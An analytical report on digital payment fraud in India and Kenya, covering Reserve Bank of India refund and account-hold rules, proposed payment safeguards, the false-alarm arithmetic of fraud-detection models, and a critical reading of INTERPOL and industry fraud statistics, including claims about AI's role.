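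The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, and it has 45 days to decide a domestic complaint. Courts had already moved in this direction. Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about 3.8 million rupees (over $40,000) to a SIM-swap victim. The court held that the entry of a one-time code did not prove the customer had been careless.

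The scheme for small losses is unusual because it pays customers who made a mistake. Someone who gave a caller their PIN and lost up to 50,000 rupees can recover 85 per cent of it, capped at 25,000 rupees, once in their lifetime. They must report the fraud to their bank and to the national portal or helpline within five days. On a loss of 20,000 rupees, the customer receives 17,000, of which the Reserve Bank pays 13,000 and the customer's bank and the recipient's bank pay 2,000 each.

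Under the scheme, a victim who loses 50,000 rupees can claim 25,000, but one who loses 50,001 can claim nothing. The average loss reported to the national portal in 2025 was about 82,000 rupees, so many victims will exceed the limit. The scheme covers only frauds in its first year.

The Reserve Bank also narrowed the rules between draft and final text. Its March draft, *Draft Reserve Bank of India (Regional Rural Banks)* (2026), counted a payment as fraudulent if the customer was "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer". The final definition omits this and covers payments made by thieves using credentials they obtained by deceit, and payments that customers approve "under coercion or duress". It therefore covers the victim of a digital arrest, but probably not someone tricked into returning a transfer that was never made. Economic Laws Practice reads the definition more broadly,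 as covering customers whom scammers manipulate into paying, so banks and victims may well go to court over it.

The directions also do not say who bears the loss when a gang frightens a customer into paying and neither the customer nor the bank was negligent. The victim can argue for a full refund because the burden of proof is on the bank. The sums are large, with digital arrest complaints averaging about 295,000 rupees between January and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026).

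Some AePS victims may be worse off than before. Under the 2017 rules, customers had three working days to report a theft, starting when the bank told them about the payment. The new five-day limit starts when the theft happens. A bank that fails to send the required text alert for a payment above 500 rupees is negligent and owes a full refund. But a customer who has changed phone numbers without telling the bank counts as negligent, and if they find the theft in a passbook a month later, they have also missed the deadline for compensation. Negligence also includes giving credentials to someone else "whether intentionally or otherwise", which could describe anyone who cannot read the menu and has an agent type the PIN.

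### The stop switch and the trusted person

In November 2026 the Reserve Bank proposed further rules to stop fraudulent payments before they happen. The draft is open for comment until 14 December, and most of it would take effect on 1 July 2027. MK's *RBI draft* describes a "Stop Switch" that would let customers block all future payments they would normally make themselves, new standing instructions and the linking of their account to new UPI apps. Incoming money, existing standing instructions and loan repayments would continue. Customers could also turn off single channels, or set limits by payment, recipient, day or time.

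A stop switch would help someone who notices an account takeover while it is happening. It would not recover money already sent or cancel standing instructions the thief had already set up. Turning the switch off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on, and banks could add a waiting period. The waiting period may matter most, because after a SIM swap the thief receives the victim's one-time codes. Victims would also need a way to use the switch without their phone, since a stolen phone is one of the most likely reasons to need it.

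The other main proposal lets a customer choose a trusted person to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If the trusted person does not approve a transfer within an hour, the bank cancels it. The arrangement is voluntary, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026). Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* reports that in April the Reserve Bank had suggested it only for people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, for payments above 50,000 rupees, with a right to opt out.

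Involving a trusted person in payments is a good answer to scams that depend on isolating the victim, because the gang would have to deceive two people. But according to Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, the arrangement would not cover UPI transfers. UPI normally limits a customer to 100,000 rupees a day, so the arrangement would still make very large thefts harder, but it would not help people with modest balances. The change from opt-out to opt-in will also matter, because the people who sign up will be those who expect to be deceived, and they are probably not the ones most at risk. Some of them will choose a relative who is after their money.

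The draft would also widen the definition of bank negligence from January 2027. Business Standard reports that the additions include failing to block a channel after repeated failed logins, failing to apply a control the customer has chosen, and collusion by employees or third parties that makes a fraud possible. If a clerk sold a customer's details and this made a fraud possible, the bank would then owe a full refund.

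### Refunds, and what they do to banks and customers

The best argument for refunds is that they put the cost of fraud on the firms that can prevent it. Customers can guard a PIN, but only a bank can limit how many accounts it opens for one face, or hold a payment that looks unlike the customer's past payments. Refunds do not reduce the thief's profit by themselves, so they prevent fraud only if banks respond to the cost by blocking more of it.

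The size of each bank's share therefore affects how much it will spend to prevent fraud. On a loss of 20,000 rupees, the Indian scheme costs each bank 2,000, so neither would spend 2,500 to prevent the loss if it considered only its own share. Under the British split, each would pay 10,000. King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's Digital Fraud Overhaul*, written about the draft, explains that the Reserve Bank planned to raise the banks' share over time to encourage them to detect fraud. The Reserve Bank has less reason to subsidise the large banks for long.

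Critics of refunds expect false claims. In India a customer could send 29,412 rupees to a friend, report a scam and collect 25,000. The lifetime limit keeps one person's gain small, but a gang that recruited 1,000 people could take 25 million rupees. The March draft required claimants to give their Aadhaar number, which would have exposed anyone who claimed at two banks. The final form instead requires a customer code, which each bank assigns to its own customers, and a signed declaration that the person has not claimed before. Britain's experience is mildly reassuring. The banks' association there counted about 8 per cent fewer authorised frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although losses rose by about 12 per cent. A wave of false claims would probably have increased the number of cases.

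Small providers have a stronger objection. HDFC can absorb a judgment of 3.8 million rupees, but the same judgment against a rural cooperative with 5,000 members would come to 760 rupees per member. The cooperative's only fault may be that it rented its connection from a firm with poor security, yet under the new rules it must refund the customer before trying to recover the money from the firm. Providers may also protect themselves by refusing customers who look risky, often the people with the fewest records. A shared fund would spread the cost, and it would still reward careful providers if each paid in according to how much stolen money its accounts received.

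### Delays, and the people who cannot wait

The Reserve Bank's April paper proposed a one-hour delay on account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees (about $108), including those made through UPI, according to Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026). The payer's bank would debit the account provisionally, and the customer could cancel within the hour. The proposal exempted payments to merchants, according to Electronic Payments International. *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay on Large Digital Payments to Combat Fraud* quotes the Bank's argument that a delay "breaks the fraudster's psychological control". Some British banks, including Monzo, already offer a similar feature, according to Payment Expert (2026).

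Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the November draft dropped the compulsory delay. There were reasonable grounds for this. A fixed threshold is easy to get around, because a scammer can ask for several payments of 9,999 rupees. It also protects people with savings more than the poor, since the average UPI payment is about an eighth of the threshold. An hour is also a long wait for someone whose relative is at a hospital that requires payment before treatment.

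Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20,000 transfers above the threshold is a scam and that a third of victims cancel within the hour. The rule would then delay about 60,000 honest payments for every theft it stopped. If it applied only to first payments to new recipients, and these made up a tenth of payments, the figure would fall to about 6,000 with little loss of protection, because scammers are nearly always new recipients. A migrant who sends money to the same sister every month would wait only once. Since October 2024, Britain has had a still narrower rule, which lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This spares most customers the delay but relies on banks to identify the right payments.

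Regulators could also act on the receiving account. Rediff's *RBI Suggests Lagged Credit and 'Kill Switch' to Fight Payment Fraud* (2026) reports that the April paper proposed limiting the total an account could receive, to make mule accounts less useful. Moneylife gives the limit as 2.5 million rupees a year for accounts that have not passed extra checks. That leaves criminals plenty of room, since about 92,000 such accounts could receive all of the 229 billion rupees that Indians reported losing in 2025. A short hold on cash withdrawals from newly opened accounts would slow a gang when speed matters most, without inconveniencing the sender. However, people who open an account to receive emergency money would have to wait for it.

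## Automated fraud detection and its errors

Banks and mobile money providers use fraud models, software that estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, to decide which payments to hold. M-Pesa averaged about 1,470 transactions a second in the year to March 2026, according to Techweez, and such software would have to score each one. Because fraud is rare, even a good model can flag far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones, and a false alarm can lock people out of their only account.

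### From a payment to a score

When a customer confirms a payment, the model scores it using the amount, the time, the handset, whether the phone number has recently moved to another SIM card, and the network of past transfers around the sender and the recipient. Mule accounts often stand out in that network because many strangers pay into them and the money leaves quickly. If the score passes a threshold, the provider acts, for example by asking the customer to confirm, delaying the payment or freezing the account.

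The table uses invented figures to show how clues combine. In this example, one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and each clue is several times as common among fraudulent payments as among legitimate ones.

| Clue | Times as common in fraud | Thief after a SIM swap | Customer who has replaced a stolen phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SIM card in the past two days | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Amount far above the sender's usual | 5 | Yes | Yes |
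| First payment to this recipient | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Many strangers paid the recipient that day | 20 | Yes | No |
| **Chance of fraud** | | **60%** | **7%** |

For the thief, the four numbers multiply to 15,000, which gives odds of fraud of 15,000 to 10,000, or a probability of 60 per cent. The customer, who might be paying a hospital from a replacement phone, shares three of the four clues, so that payment scores 7 per cent, about 700 times the average.

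Simple multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, which they rarely are. Machine-learning models allow for overlap between clues by estimating their weights from past payments that the provider has labelled as fraudulent or honest. Those labels depend heavily on complaints. If some victims rarely complain, the provider labels the thefts from them as honest payments, and the model gets worse at catching later thefts from them.

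### Why most alerts can be false

Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are fraudulent. If *q* is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, *d* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, meaning the share of honest payments that the model flags, then

**precision = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)**

M-Pesa processed about 102 million transactions a day in the year to March 2025. If one in 10,000 were fraudulent, a model that caught 94 per cent of frauds and flagged 0.5 per cent of legitimate payments would catch about 9,600 of the 10,200 frauds and raise about 510,000 false alarms. Under 2 per cent of its alerts would be actual fraud. Overall accuracy means little here, because this model would classify 99.5 per cent of payments correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.99 per cent.

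The next table shows the effect of a lower false alarm rate. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day.

| Honest payments flagged | False alarms a day | Alerts that are real | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 510,000 | 1.8% | 5,400 |
| 0.05% | 51,000 | 16% | 630 |
| 0.01% | 10,200 | 48% | 210 |
| 0.001% | 1,020 | 90% | 110 |

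For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the fraud rate. The table overstates the model's performance in the lower rows because it keeps recall at 94 per cent, although a stricter threshold lets more fraud through. If recall fell to 60 per cent in the third row, the model would catch about 6,100 frauds a day and only 38 per cent of alerts would be real. M-Pesa's traffic has since grown to about 127 million transactions a day, which raises every count by a quarter but does not change the percentages.

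The fraud rate of one in 10,000 is a guess, but reported losses allow a rough check. Njaaga's *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise* puts Kenya's mobile money fraud losses at 1.09 billion shillings in 11 months of 2026. That is about one shilling in every 35,000 that moved through M-Pesa at the previous year's pace. If those losses are only the 6 per cent of attempted fraud that a model missed, fraudsters tried to take about one shilling in 2,100. If these shares of value were also shares of payments, precision in the first row would be between 0.5 and 8 per cent, so most alerts would be false in either case.

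A provider could also exempt tiny payments from screening. Techweez reports that free transactions (transfers up to 100 shillings and shop payments up to 200) made up 36.8 per cent of M-Pesa's volume. Exempting them would remove more than a third of the false alarms, though precision in the first row would still be only about 3 per cent.

How much these errors matter depends on what the provider does with an alert. Suppose a payment has a chance *x* of being fraudulent, and acting on the alert saves *L* if the payment is fraudulent but costs the customer *H* if it is honest. Acting is worthwhile only if *x* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). For a theft of 1,030 shillings, a warning message that costs an honest customer 5 shillings' worth of trouble is justified if the chance of fraud is above about 0.5 per cent. A delay that costs 50 shillings is justified above about 5 per cent, and a two-week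 wallet freeze, if it does 3,000 shillings' worth of harm, above about 74 per cent.

When less than 2 per cent of alerts are real, they therefore justify little more than a warning. But warnings can fail. After a SIM swap, the thief receives the warning and confirms the payment, while a scam victim may confirm because the caller said to. Based on the figures in the first row of the table, the average M-Pesa customer would also see about five false warnings a year and might stop reading them.

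### Safaricom's 94 per cent

The recall figure in the example comes from Safaricom, whose chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, announced in October 2026 that the company uses AI to prevent 94 per cent of attempted fraud in real time (Whitehead, 2026, *Safaricom Says AI Blocks 94% of Fraud*). *How Safaricom Is Tackling Cyber Threats to Protect Transactions* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that the software analyses customers' behaviour, learns transaction patterns and identifies likely sources of risk. It also describes the 94 per cent figure as Ndegwa's own assessment.

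Ndegwa's figure leaves out the false alarm rate, which is needed to calculate precision and matters because a company could stop all fraud by blocking every payment. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. As with its SIM-swap rate, Safaricom can count only the cases it recognises. If thousands of clumsy login attempts each count as much as one well-planned SIM swap, the company could stop 94 per cent of attempts but a much smaller share of the money lost to fraud.

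In its annual sustainability report, Safaricom also said that fraud incidents fell by 82 per cent in the year to March 2026, short of a target of 90 per cent, and that it recovered 46 per cent of reported fraud losses, according to Wakoba. These are again the company's own figures, and the 82 per cent is hard to interpret without the number of incidents. A model that looks for unusual behaviour would probably struggle most with social engineering, the company's leading threat that year.

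### One ledger or many banks

Safaricom should nevertheless find fraud easier to detect than most banks do, because M-Pesa's ledger shows both sides of a transfer, whereas a bank sees only its own customer's side when money moves to another bank. If a gang splits stolen money between four M-Pesa accounts, Safaricom can follow all of it at once, but an Indian bank might have to contact four other banks. As the phone operator, Safaricom also knows when a number has moved to a new SIM card. Its recovery rate of 46 per cent, compared with 6.66 per cent for Indian banks, is consistent with this advantage, although the two rates cover different kinds of loss.

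The advantage ends when somebody withdraws cash or sends the money to another network. When a family shares a phone, the account history also mixes several people's habits, which makes unusual behaviour harder to recognise. TechCabal's *The telecom that built a bank by accident* (2025) describes Safaricom as both a participant in the payment system and its gatekeeper. A customer wrongly blocked by a small bank can often go to another, but few Kenyans could easily do without M-Pesa.

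India is trying to give its many banks a similar shared view. The Reserve Bank's Innovation Hub built MuleHunter.AI, which looks for mule accounts by tracking money that arrives from several sources and leaves quickly, and by checking internet addresses, devices and fake identity documents, according to George (2026) in the Malayalam newspaper *Mathrubhumi*. Once a bank has identified a mule account, it shares the details through a registry that other banks can search when somebody applies for an account. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reports that six banks had joined by June 2026. The government's financial services secretary had urged banks to adopt the tool in April, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026).

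The second stage is the India Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, which the government set up to share fraud alerts between banks in real time, according to The Pioneer's *Govt sets up India Digital Payment Intelligence Corp to contain cyber frauds* (2026). Its platform will rate both the payer and the recipient as low, medium or high risk. K. Satyanarayana Raju, the corporation's head, told Saha that a bank could pass a low-risk payment at once, delay a medium-risk one and check a high-risk one further. Each bank will decide how much risk to accept. In September 2026 the platform was running as a pilot in eight banks, according to Rao's *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). The deputy governor who announced this gave no results.

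A shared registry also spreads mistakes, because if one bank wrongly lists a customer, every other bank may treat that person as a suspect. Official totals do not show how often this happens. ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026) reports that the authorities had identified 2.74 million mule accounts and prevented fraud worth 95 billion rupees (about $1 billion). *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (Gupta, 2026) cites 3.29 million accounts on the cybercrime centre's registry by June 2026. Neither total separates the accounts that software found from those that victims reported, or shows how many turned out to belong to honest people.

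South Africa's banks are using a different source of information, the phone network. Scam Signal, which started there in October 2025, lets a bank query the operator's network while a customer is making a payment, as Gorman explains in *Scam Signal launches in South Africa to tackle APP fraud*. Scammers often stay on the line to coach the victim, so a call in progress during an unusual payment is a clue to fraud that only the operator has. Scam Signal would probably not help against digital arrest gangs that keep victims on WhatsApp, since the operator cannot easily tell a WhatsApp call from other internet traffic.

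Gorman, who works for the GSMA, reports that the British version improved detection by up to 40 per cent, with a false positive ratio of 3:1 "for certain strategies". This presumably means three false alarms for each real fraud, or a precision of 25 per cent. To match that precision at 94 per cent recall, the M-Pesa example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03 per cent. But these are the best results, as "up to" and "certain strategies" indicate, and the GSMA represents the operators that supply the data. Gorman gives no results from South Africa.

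### What researchers have tested on African data

Outside researchers rarely get access to real payment data. Vota (2026) notes in *3 Reasons Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion Problem* that one team had to create a synthetic dataset because Ugandan operators refused to share theirs. Some researchers have therefore studied scam messages, which users can share themselves.

For *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scam Messages in Ghana*, Salifu and Nantogmah (2026) collected 220 texts from mobile money users between May and August 2026, of which 140 were scams and 80 were genuine. They replaced every amount, phone number and dialling code with a placeholder so that the software would learn the wording and not particular numbers. They trained three simple classifiers on 176 of the messages and tested them on the other 44. Two classified all 44 correctly, and the third misclassified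 one genuine payment alert as a scam. When the researchers repeatedly trained the classifiers on part of the 176 messages and tested them on the rest, average accuracy ranged from 92.0 to 96.6 per cent.

The test included only 16 genuine messages. A classifier that wrongly flagged one genuine message in six would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 16 right, so the perfect score does not rule out a high false alarm rate. Salifu and Nantogmah call the work a proof of concept. They note that many of the texts follow set templates, that some kinds of scam had only a handful of examples, and that they did not test deliberate misspellings such as "P1N".

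The clues are also easy to fake. Words such as "send" and "claim" pointed to scams, while "balance" and "do not share" pointed to genuine messages, so a scammer could ask a chatbot for a version that avoids the first group and includes the second. In wrong-transfer scams where the fraudster really sends the money, the receipt is genuine. However, the best classifier took up only 0.18 megabytes, so an operator could use it as an inexpensive first filter.

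GuardSec, a website from the Republic of Congo, lets anyone check a suspicious link, phone number, email address or business. In *GuardSec*, Bansimba and Babindamana (2026) tested it on 312 items from real use, and it scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They set it to weigh a missed scam three times as heavily as a false alarm, which is reasonable for a site that only gives advice but would be a poor setting for software that freezes accounts. They also cite research in which fraud models trained on European or North American data missed more African fraud, with the share of missed cases rising by 18 to 24 percentage points.

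### Who gets flagged

False alarms may affect some users more than others. Vota argues that a first-time rural user, who makes payments at irregular times and for unusual amounts, resembles a fraudster to a model trained mostly on urban customers who make frequent payments. People who use USSD menus also generate none of the signals that a smartphone app collects, so the model has less evidence that they are genuine. Vota concedes that no public data show whether such users face more false alarms. No operator of a major African mobile money service has published an audit of false alarms by sex, region or frequency of use.

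Some legitimate accounts look much like mule accounts. The treasurer of a savings group collects money from many people and pays it out to one member, often on the same day. A migrant may collect colleagues' wages and send them home in one transfer. Market traders handle many payments, so they face more false alarms. If 0.5 per cent of legitimate payments were wrongly flagged, a stallholder who takes 100 payments a day would have one flagged every two days on average. These people can usually explain where the money came from, but few have invoices to prove it.

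A frozen wallet can stop a person with no other account from buying food. In the earlier calculation, a freeze was justified only if the chance of fraud was at least 74 per cent. For someone who would lose a week's trade, worth perhaps 10,000 shillings, the threshold would be above 90 per cent.

### India's rules for holding suspect money

In August 2026, India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank to set a procedure for temporary holds on suspected mule accounts. The Reserve Bank issued a draft in September (Business Standard, *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts*, 2026) and the final version on 27 November. *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (Business Standard, 2026) and *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (Webindia123, 2026) describe the final terms.

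| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | The bank's monitoring software flags a payment of 1,000 rupees or more | The bank judges a payment or account highly suspicious |
| What the bank does | Must hold the money at once | May hold it, with approval from a senior level |
| Time for the customer to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Time for the bank to decide | 10 days | 7 days |
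| Release if no authority extends the hold | 31st day after the report to police, and at most 60 days in all | 31st day after the report to police, if the bank is satisfied with its checks |
| Start date | 1 April 2027 | By 1 July 2027 |

The draft rules would have made banks hold every payment flagged by mistake. UPI carries about 650 million payments a day. If a quarter of them were above 1,000 rupees and the banks' software wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of those, banks would have held some 16,000 legitimate payments every day. The final rules require a person to approve each hold, and the Reserve Bank adds that "mechanical application of hold at account level shall be avoided".

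The shorter deadlines help customers who can respond quickly but are harder on those who cannot read the notice, have changed their phone number or need a document from a distant village. Someone whose explanation the bank rejects could wait about 45 days even if the police never act, and longer if the bank is not satisfied with its own checks. Customers can complain to a named officer, but the bank has 30 days to resolve the complaint, which is too long for someone who needs the money for rent.

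Gupta doubts that small cooperative banks can use this power fairly, because they lack the 24-hour fraud desks of large banks. In Singapore, the police decide whether to restrict the account of someone being scammed, and the customer can appeal. In India, such orders would usually come after the money had gone. A small bank that freezes a whole account could reduce the harm by letting the customer withdraw enough for food and transport.

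Banks must record the dates and reasons for placing and lifting each hold, and keep these records for five years. If the Reserve Bank used them to publish the total number of holds lifted after customers explained themselves, the public would have its first measure of how often the software and the staff are wrong.

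## How much fraud there is and how much AI adds

Nobody publishes how often India's banks put holds on honest customers' money, and the figures for fraud are only a little better. Many of the most quoted numbers for Africa come from the *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Because of where they come from, three of these numbers don't show that fraud is soaring or that AI is the main reason, as they seem to. Fraud may still be a large and growing problem.

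### INTERPOL's 55 per cent

In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". That figure is probably the share of police respondents who said they see AI at least occasionally, not the share of crimes that involve it. The assessment splits it into 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently", but a single crime either involves AI or does not. INTERPOL's chart also shows five possible answers, from "frequently" to "never" and "not sure", as a survey question would.

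INTERPOL sent its survey to 49 African countries and 36 replied. The 55 per cent almost certainly means that police in 20 of those 36 countries saw AI at least occasionally, though this is an inference because INTERPOL does not explain the calculation. Seventeen countries out of 36 is 47 per cent, and three is 8 per cent. Twenty is 55.6 per cent, which would round to 56, so INTERPOL probably added the two rounded numbers. Other percentages from the survey also match whole numbers of countries. For example, 97 per cent reported mobile money fraud, which is 35 out of 36, and 72 per cent reported scam centres, which is 26.

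We can infer very little from these survey answers about the share of crimes that involve AI. If AI featured in 50 per cent of cases in the three countries that answered "frequently", 5 per cent in the 17 that answered "occasionally" and 1 per cent in the other 16, the average across countries would be 7 per cent. If the shares were 80, 30 and 5 per cent, it would be 23 per cent. Both sets of figures are invented, but either would fit the survey answers.

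The survey answers are also impressions. INTERPOL found that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated content, so they may miss it in some cases and wrongly assume it in others. Only 56 per cent of East African countries replied, compared with 94 per cent in West Africa, so survey coverage is weakest in the region where INTERPOL considers mobile money most central to crime. INTERPOL's statement that cybercrime exceeds 30 per cent of recorded crime in West and Southern Africa is also based on countries' own estimates, which its chart labels "perceived".

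### Two police operations

INTERPOL also reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and that the number of victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000, mainly because of AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated deception. It credits the figures to Microsoft, but they originally came from INTERPOL itself, which had published them as the results of two police operations. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025) took them from INTERPOL, and Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits them to the World Economic Forum.

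| | Serengeti | Serengeti 2.0 | Serengeti 2.0 without one Zambian scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September–October 2024 | June–August 2025 | |
| Losses | $193 million | $485 million | $185 million |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 | about 22,900 |

The totals cover only the cases that police pursued in those weeks, and one very large case accounts for the rise between the two operations. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) describes a Zambian investment fraud with 65,000 victims and estimated losses of $300 million. Without it, losses would have fallen by 4 per cent and the number of victims by about a third.

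Some of the losses were also outside Africa. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) links the first operation's cases to nearly $193 million in losses "worldwide". CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* attributes the second operation's $485 million to crimes allegedly committed by the people involved, some of which may have taken place in earlier years. INTERPOL's announcement of the second operation does not mention AI. According to the announcement, the Zambian fraudsters used advertising campaigns that promised high returns on cryptocurrency.

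### The 327 per cent rise in Kenyan SIM swaps

According to INTERPOL, SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose by 327 per cent in 2025, and criminals obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets. The percentage comes from Safaricom, whose SIM-swap investigations rose by only 36, from 11 to 47. allAfrica reports that Safaricom's investigations into staff breaches involving unauthorised access fell from 92 to 57 over the same period. The combined total went from 103 to 104, so part of the rise could reflect a change in how Safaricom classified cases.

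INTERPOL's figures of 123,000 SIM cards and $3.8 million do not appear in the article it cites. Both closely resemble figures from the Fuliza loan fraud of January 2022, which involved over 123,000 newly registered lines and no SIM swaps. *Scammers Breached National Registration Bureau to Fraudulently Register SIM Cards* (Abuya, 2023) puts the takings at almost 500 million shillings, or about $3.8 million at 2025 exchange rates. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* then converted INTERPOL's dollar figure back into shillings and reported it as a 2025 loss.

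A rough check shows that INTERPOL's figure is unlikely. Tech-ish (2025) reports that Safaricom handles about 28,000 SIM-swap requests a day. At the company's rate of 40 fraudulent swaps in every 750,000, that is about 545 fraudulent swaps a year. INTERPOL's figure is more than 200 times higher and would mean that about one replacement SIM in 80 went to a thief. The true number is probably above 545, but no published evidence suggests a gap that wide.

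### What Kenya and India count

Kenya's central bank publishes a firmer series, which covers fraud against banks and their customers. allAfrica gives the figures for 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 173 | 353 |
| Money exposed to fraud (million shillings) | 680.9 | 1,960 |
| Money lost (million shillings) | 412.5 | 1,590 |
| Lost through mobile banking | 182.4 | 810.7 |
| Lost through cards | 15.6 | 263.3 |
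| Lost through identity theft | 32.6 | 199.1 |

Losses nearly quadrupled in a year. According to Njaaga, they then rose by only about a fifth, to 1.9 billion shillings (about $15 million) in 2025. The average loss in 2024 was 4.5 million shillings (about $35,000) a case, so the series mostly records large thefts, and a few of them can move the total. The series also excludes M-Pesa, since mobile money fraud losses appear separately, at 1.09 billion shillings in 11 months of 2026.

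According to allAfrica, a government committee on cybercrime reviewed 102 reports of computer fraud between February and July 2026. Mobile money was the payment method or destination in 51 of them, but the committee classed only 19 as mobile money fraud. In the others, mobile money was presumably just how the victim paid, for example into one of the 16 investment and foreign exchange schemes or the 12 cryptocurrency schemes. Twenty-three cases, which may overlap with these, were linked to phone lines or SIM cards. The sample is small, but it is firmer evidence on methods than the GSMA's 2024 survey, which collected opinions from the industry.

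India has the largest total of reported losses. The home ministry told parliament that they tripled from about 75 billion rupees in 2023 to 228 billion in 2024. They were almost unchanged in 2025, at 229 billion rupees (about $2.6 billion) across 2.8 million reports. A private report described in Business Today's *What a new report says about India's digital banking frauds* (2026) found that attempted fraud sessions in India fell by 12 per cent while the value of attempted fraudulent payments rose by 35 per cent. If the two figures cover the same attempts, the average value per session rose by about half.

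### What victims leave out and what sellers add

Reported losses equal actual losses multiplied by the share that victims report. If an easier reporting system raises that share from 10 to 20 per cent while actual losses stay at 100 million shillings, the official figure doubles with no extra crime. In Kenya, nearly 70 per cent of the 102 cases were reported in the second half of the six months, which a better-known reporting channel could explain as easily as more fraud.

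The 102 reports leave much unrecorded, since more than half of the Kenyans in the Innovations for Poverty Action phone survey had faced phishing. Someone who has lost 1,000 shillings and expects no refund has little reason to spend a morning at a police station. Companies also leave fraud unreported. In INTERPOL's survey, 89 per cent of countries called underreporting a pervasive problem, citing fear of reputational damage and the lack of formal ways to report. Rich countries have this problem too. The American consumer regulator estimated that fraud losses in 2022 might have reached $137 billion after allowing for underreporting, compared with about $9 billion reported.

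Some larger totals come from companies that sell security. Techweez (2026) reports an estimate that Kenya lost 29.9 billion shillings ($230 million) to cybercrime between July and September 2025. The estimate comes from an assessment based on the work of Smartcomply, a compliance technology company that is expanding into East Africa. At that rate, Kenya would lose about 120 billion shillings a year, some 40 times the recorded bank and mobile money losses combined. Smartcomply's figure covers more kinds of crime, and the official figures are certainly too low, but it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the difference.

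INTERPOL's estimate that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage across Africa in 2025 comes from Serianu, a Kenyan security firm. The estimate is not absurd, since it works out at a little over $3 per African, nearly twice what Indians reported losing per person. But INTERPOL compares the damage with $15.3 billion of spending on cybersecurity and says the imbalance shows vulnerability, although the spending was three times the damage. An earlier Serianu estimate, of $4.12 billion for 2021, circulated with the claim that cybercrime had cut Africa's GDP by more than 10 per cent, but $4.12 billion was about 0.15 per cent of Africa's GDP at the time.

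The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, whose members include companies that sell fraud protection, used a 2024 online survey to produce a far higher estimate, putting scam losses in Kenya at 3.6 per cent of GDP. That would be roughly 580 billion shillings, or about 19,000 shillings ($145) per adult, equal to 18 average M-Pesa payments. In a survey like this, a few people who report very large losses can raise the average, and people who answer online surveys are more exposed to online scams than those who use a basic phone. The true figure probably lies between the official totals and the sellers' estimates, but that range is too wide to be much help.

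### How much of the loss AI adds

Even an accurate count of cases involving AI would not show how much fraud AI causes. A scammer who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a text might have sent the text anyway. If *a* is the share of losses in cases where criminals used AI, and *w* is the share of those losses that would have happened without it, then AI adds

***a*(1 − *w*)**

of all losses. If AI featured in cases that made up 20 per cent of losses, and three-quarters of that money would have gone anyway, AI would account for 5 per cent. Nobody has measured *w* for mobile money, and *a* is little better than a guess. INTERPOL's clearest African example is a deepfake video of a prominent Ugandan that promoted a fake investment scheme, which took more than $2 million. Some victims might also have believed an advert with a stolen photograph.

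Estimates of criminals' profits can be similarly misleading. Microsoft claims in its article's headline that threats such as AI-enhanced phishing can make attacks up to 50 times as profitable. Suppose a scammer takes an average of 20 cents per attempt and spends 19.7 cents on it, for a profit of 0.3 cents. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents, the profit rises to 15 cents, 50 times as much, but victims lose the same amount. Total losses rise only if the higher profit leads to more attempts or AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

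The loss figures offer a partial test, because higher profits should lead to more attempts. If the main change were that attempts became cheaper, there should be more of them and the average theft should be smaller, since poorer people would become worth targeting. The Indian banking data show fewer attempts, with more money at stake in each. In Kenya, the average bank fraud nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Both changes are more consistent with gangs concentrating on people with savings than with gangs using software to reach everybody. However, the bank figures would miss a wave of small thefts from mobile wallets, because the victims seldom appear in any statistics.

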